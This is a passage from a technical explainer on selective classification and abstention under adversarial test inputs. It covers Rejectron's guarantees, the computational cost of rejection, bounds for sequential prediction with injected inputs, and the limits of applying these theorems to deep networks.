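√( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

The table shows this value for δ = 0.01. The last row is for linear classifiers that work directly on the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image.

| | VC dimension | n = 10,000 | n = 1 million | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
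| Thresholds | 1 | 5.4% | 0.65% | 0.07% |
| Linear, 10 features | 11 | 17.8% | 2.1% | 0.25% |
| Linear, 3,072 features | 3,073 | no guarantee | 35.9% | 4.1% |

Four times as much data roughly halves the limit, whereas it would cut an ordinary classifier's error limit to about a quarter if the test inputs came from the training distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that this slower improvement is unavoidable for some classes, where no learner can do better than a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

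The error rate is a share of the whole batch, not of the answered inputs. If ε is 5% and Rejectron rejects 90% of the batch, half of its answers could be wrong. There is also no absolute limit on how much of the batch it rejects, and an attacker who replaces every input can make it reject everything.

The guarantee also weakens quickly when no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one has an error rate of up to η on both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections will both stay below √(η/8). For η = 1%, that is about 3.5%. Rejectron comes close to this limit.

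### The computational cost

Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard even for some very simple classes, so there is probably no efficient general method. The ordinary training problem can be much easier, because some classifier fits all the data. Rejectron's artificial dataset reverses the labels on the test inputs, and usually no classifier fits the whole dataset.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that a weaker subroutine is enough, one that has to tolerate wrong labels in only one class. Their algorithm splits the inputs by whether h labels them positive or negative. Within each group, it trains classifiers to distinguish test inputs from training inputs with very few false alarms, and rejects the inputs they classify as test inputs.

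The separation is necessary. Suppose the classifiers are lines through the origin, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the batch also contains v and −v, which lie in another direction. The labels of u and −u do not determine those of v and −v, so the learner must reject the new pair. No line through the origin has both u and −u on one side, so none can separate the training pair from the new pair. But if h labels u and v positive, a line can separate u from v.

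Kalai and Kanade also proved that any efficient solution to the rejection problem would solve the one-sided noise problem, so no weaker subroutine would suffice. The rejection problem appears to be harder than learning from clean labels and easier than learning from arbitrarily noisy ones. Rules such as "A and B and not C" are easy to learn from clean labels, but an efficient method for learning them with arbitrary test inputs would also solve the long-standing open problem of efficiently learning rules that join several such conditions with "or".

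Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, when the training distribution can be anything, accepting or rejecting a whole batch is not fundamentally easier than rejecting individual inputs. A program that rejects a batch has in effect distinguished two distributions, and applying it repeatedly to smaller regions yields a program that rejects individual inputs. Linear classifiers therefore face the same obstacle in both tasks, even when all data lie well away from the boundary.

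One of the two known ways around it is to assume a well-behaved training distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives an algorithm for linear classifiers when the training inputs are normally distributed. Its running time is polynomial in k^log(1/ε), where k is the number of features and ε is the error rate, so for any fixed error rate it grows only polynomially with k.

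The other is to let the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test inputs. Klivans and colleagues showed that the learner can then solve the problem efficiently for linear classifiers with any training distribution. In the basic step, all inputs have length 1 and the true score is w·x, where w also has length 1. The learner uses its questions to find an estimate ŵ within γ/3 of w, and answers only where |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3. The two scores differ by at most γ/3, so they have the same sign on every input the learner answers, and every answer is right. For the same reason, the learner answers every input where |w·x| is at least γ. If too few training inputs have such scores, the algorithm transforms the data so that more do, then repeats the step on the inputs still unanswered.

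### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A spam filter or a car cannot wait for a large batch of inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers T rounds with one input each. In each round, the input either comes from a fixed distribution or is injected by an attacker. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, but never finds out whether the input was injected. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input came from the fixed distribution, so the attacker can be allowed to inject any number of inputs.

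For thresholds, an attacker who always submits inputs from the gap can make a learner that never abstains err in a constant fraction of rounds. The cautious rule makes no errors, and an injected input with its correct label can only narrow the gap. After n ordinary inputs, the rule abstains on the next one with probability at most about 2/n, so over T rounds it wrongly abstains at most about 2 log T times on average, or about 28 times in a million rounds.

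For other classes, the rule can again be far too cautious. Suppose the positive inputs form up to m separate intervals on a line. If some of these intervals have not yet appeared in the data, almost any new input could lie in one of them. Goel and colleagues propose answering only when the nearest known inputs on both sides have the same label. Each error then reveals a new interval or a new gap, so there are at most about 2m errors and about 2m log T wrong abstentions.

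Their general algorithm also learns from its mistakes, but it requires the distribution of ordinary inputs to be known. It considers the classifiers that fit all the labels so far and calculates the probability ρ that they can label k random ordinary inputs in every possible way. k starts at the VC dimension d and drops by one whenever ρ becomes small enough. For each new input, the algorithm calculates what ρ would become under either label. If ρ would stay at 60% or more of its current value in both cases, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise, it gives the label that would leave ρ higher. If that label is wrong, ρ falls by more than 40%, which limits the number of errors.

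The expected number of errors is on the order of d² log T, with at most 6d wrong abstentions. For linear classifiers with ten features and a million rounds, that means fewer than 2,000 errors and 66 wrong abstentions, even if nearly all inputs are injected. The learner does not need to see the correct label after abstaining. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrected inaccuracies in the proofs and gave the first analysis with noisy labels, though only for thresholds.

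### The 2026 bounds for an unknown distribution

Knowing the distribution is a strong requirement, since the number of samples needed to estimate ρ directly would grow as T raised to a power proportional to d. Without this knowledge, Goel and colleagues could handle only classes with a VC dimension of 1 and axis-aligned boxes. For VC dimension 1, they proved limits of 2√(T log T) errors and √(T log T) wrong abstentions, or about 7,400 and 3,700 in a million rounds.

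In February 2026, Edelman and Goel proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that much of this increase is unavoidable. In their example, the inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each classifier labels one path from the root to a leaf positive and everything else negative. With a million rounds, the attacker picks a random path and divides the rounds into about 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the path. That node has roughly 1,000 children, only one of which is on the path. One randomly chosen block contains ordinary inputs, and the attacker injects the inputs in all the others.

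The learner cannot tell the blocks apart. If it abstains, the chance that the input was ordinary is about 1 in 1,000. If it answers "negative", the chance of an error is of the same order until the path's next node turns up. Each round therefore adds about 1/√T to its loss on average, whatever it does, and the total is on the order of √T. A learner that knew the distribution would recognise the ordinary block.

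Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, turned this into a trade-off. For a certain class with VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, every learner faces an attack that causes an expected

T^α / 32 errors or T^(1−α) / 2 wrong abstentions,

or more. The attacker can plan all the injections in advance. For a million rounds, the limits are:

| α | Errors | Wrong abstentions |
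|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 5,000 |
| 1/2 | 31 | 500 |
| 2/3 | 313 | 50 |

A learner that averages fewer than three errors under every attack must therefore wrongly abstain at least 5,000 times under some attack. For classes with VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues' algorithm can reach any point on this trade-off, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

For larger VC dimensions, the known algorithms do worse. Edelman and Goel achieve a total on the order of T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, for straight-line boundaries in the plane. Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, works for every class with finite VC dimension if the attacker plans the injections in advance. For any α up to 1/3, it makes on the order of T^(3α) errors and d² · (log T)^(5/3) · T^(1−α) wrong abstentions. A similar result holds for linear classifiers when the attacker reacts to the learner. Researchers don't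 yet know whether every class with finite VC dimension is learnable against such an attacker.

AbstainBoost proves that learning is possible, but it isn't a usable program. It runs a separate learner for every guess about which rounds were ordinary and what their labels were, then combines the learners' answers by vote. For a million rounds, any setting with a useful guarantee requires 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ learners. The limits are also weak. With α = 1/4 and d = 11, the limit on wrong abstentions exceeds the number of rounds, T, until T is about 2 × 10¹⁹, even if the hidden constant is 1.

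### Applying the theorems to deep networks

A large network can fit its training data and still give almost any label to a new input, so the cautious rule would reject nearly everything. Rejectron's guarantee is too weak to be useful for the same reason. The VC dimension of a ReLU network can be at least as large as its number of weights. With a VC dimension of one million, the guarantee's limit on errors and rejections would not fall below 100% until there were about 53 million training examples and as many test inputs, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

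The theorems assume that any classifier that fits the data could be the correct one, but gradient descent finds only some of these classifiers. A guarantee restricted to the networks it finds could be much stronger, but it would require showing that one of them classifies the attacker's inputs correctly. Using gradient descent as the subroutine in step 2 would also weaken the proof, because if it misses a network that disagrees with h, Rejectron may stop too early and accept more errors than ε allows.

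These guarantees differ from those under a perturbation budget. If every photograph in a batch has been changed slightly, Rejectron may reject the entire batch without violating its theorem. Tramèr's reduction from detectors to ordinary classifiers does not apply to Rejectron, because the reduction requires a detector that is safe against every change within the budget, and Rejectron protects only against the inputs that actually arrive.

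Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified method on eight lower-case handwritten letters. They trained one model to classify the letters and another to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, then rejected whatever looked most like a test input. For the attack, they found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 nearly identical copies of it to the test batch. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain but ignores the test batch, rejected 24% of the images and misclassified 77% of the rest. With a suitable threshold, the simplified method made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters, whether it used a small neural network or a random forest. However, this attack was easy to detect because half of the 48,000 test images were near-copies of eight images.
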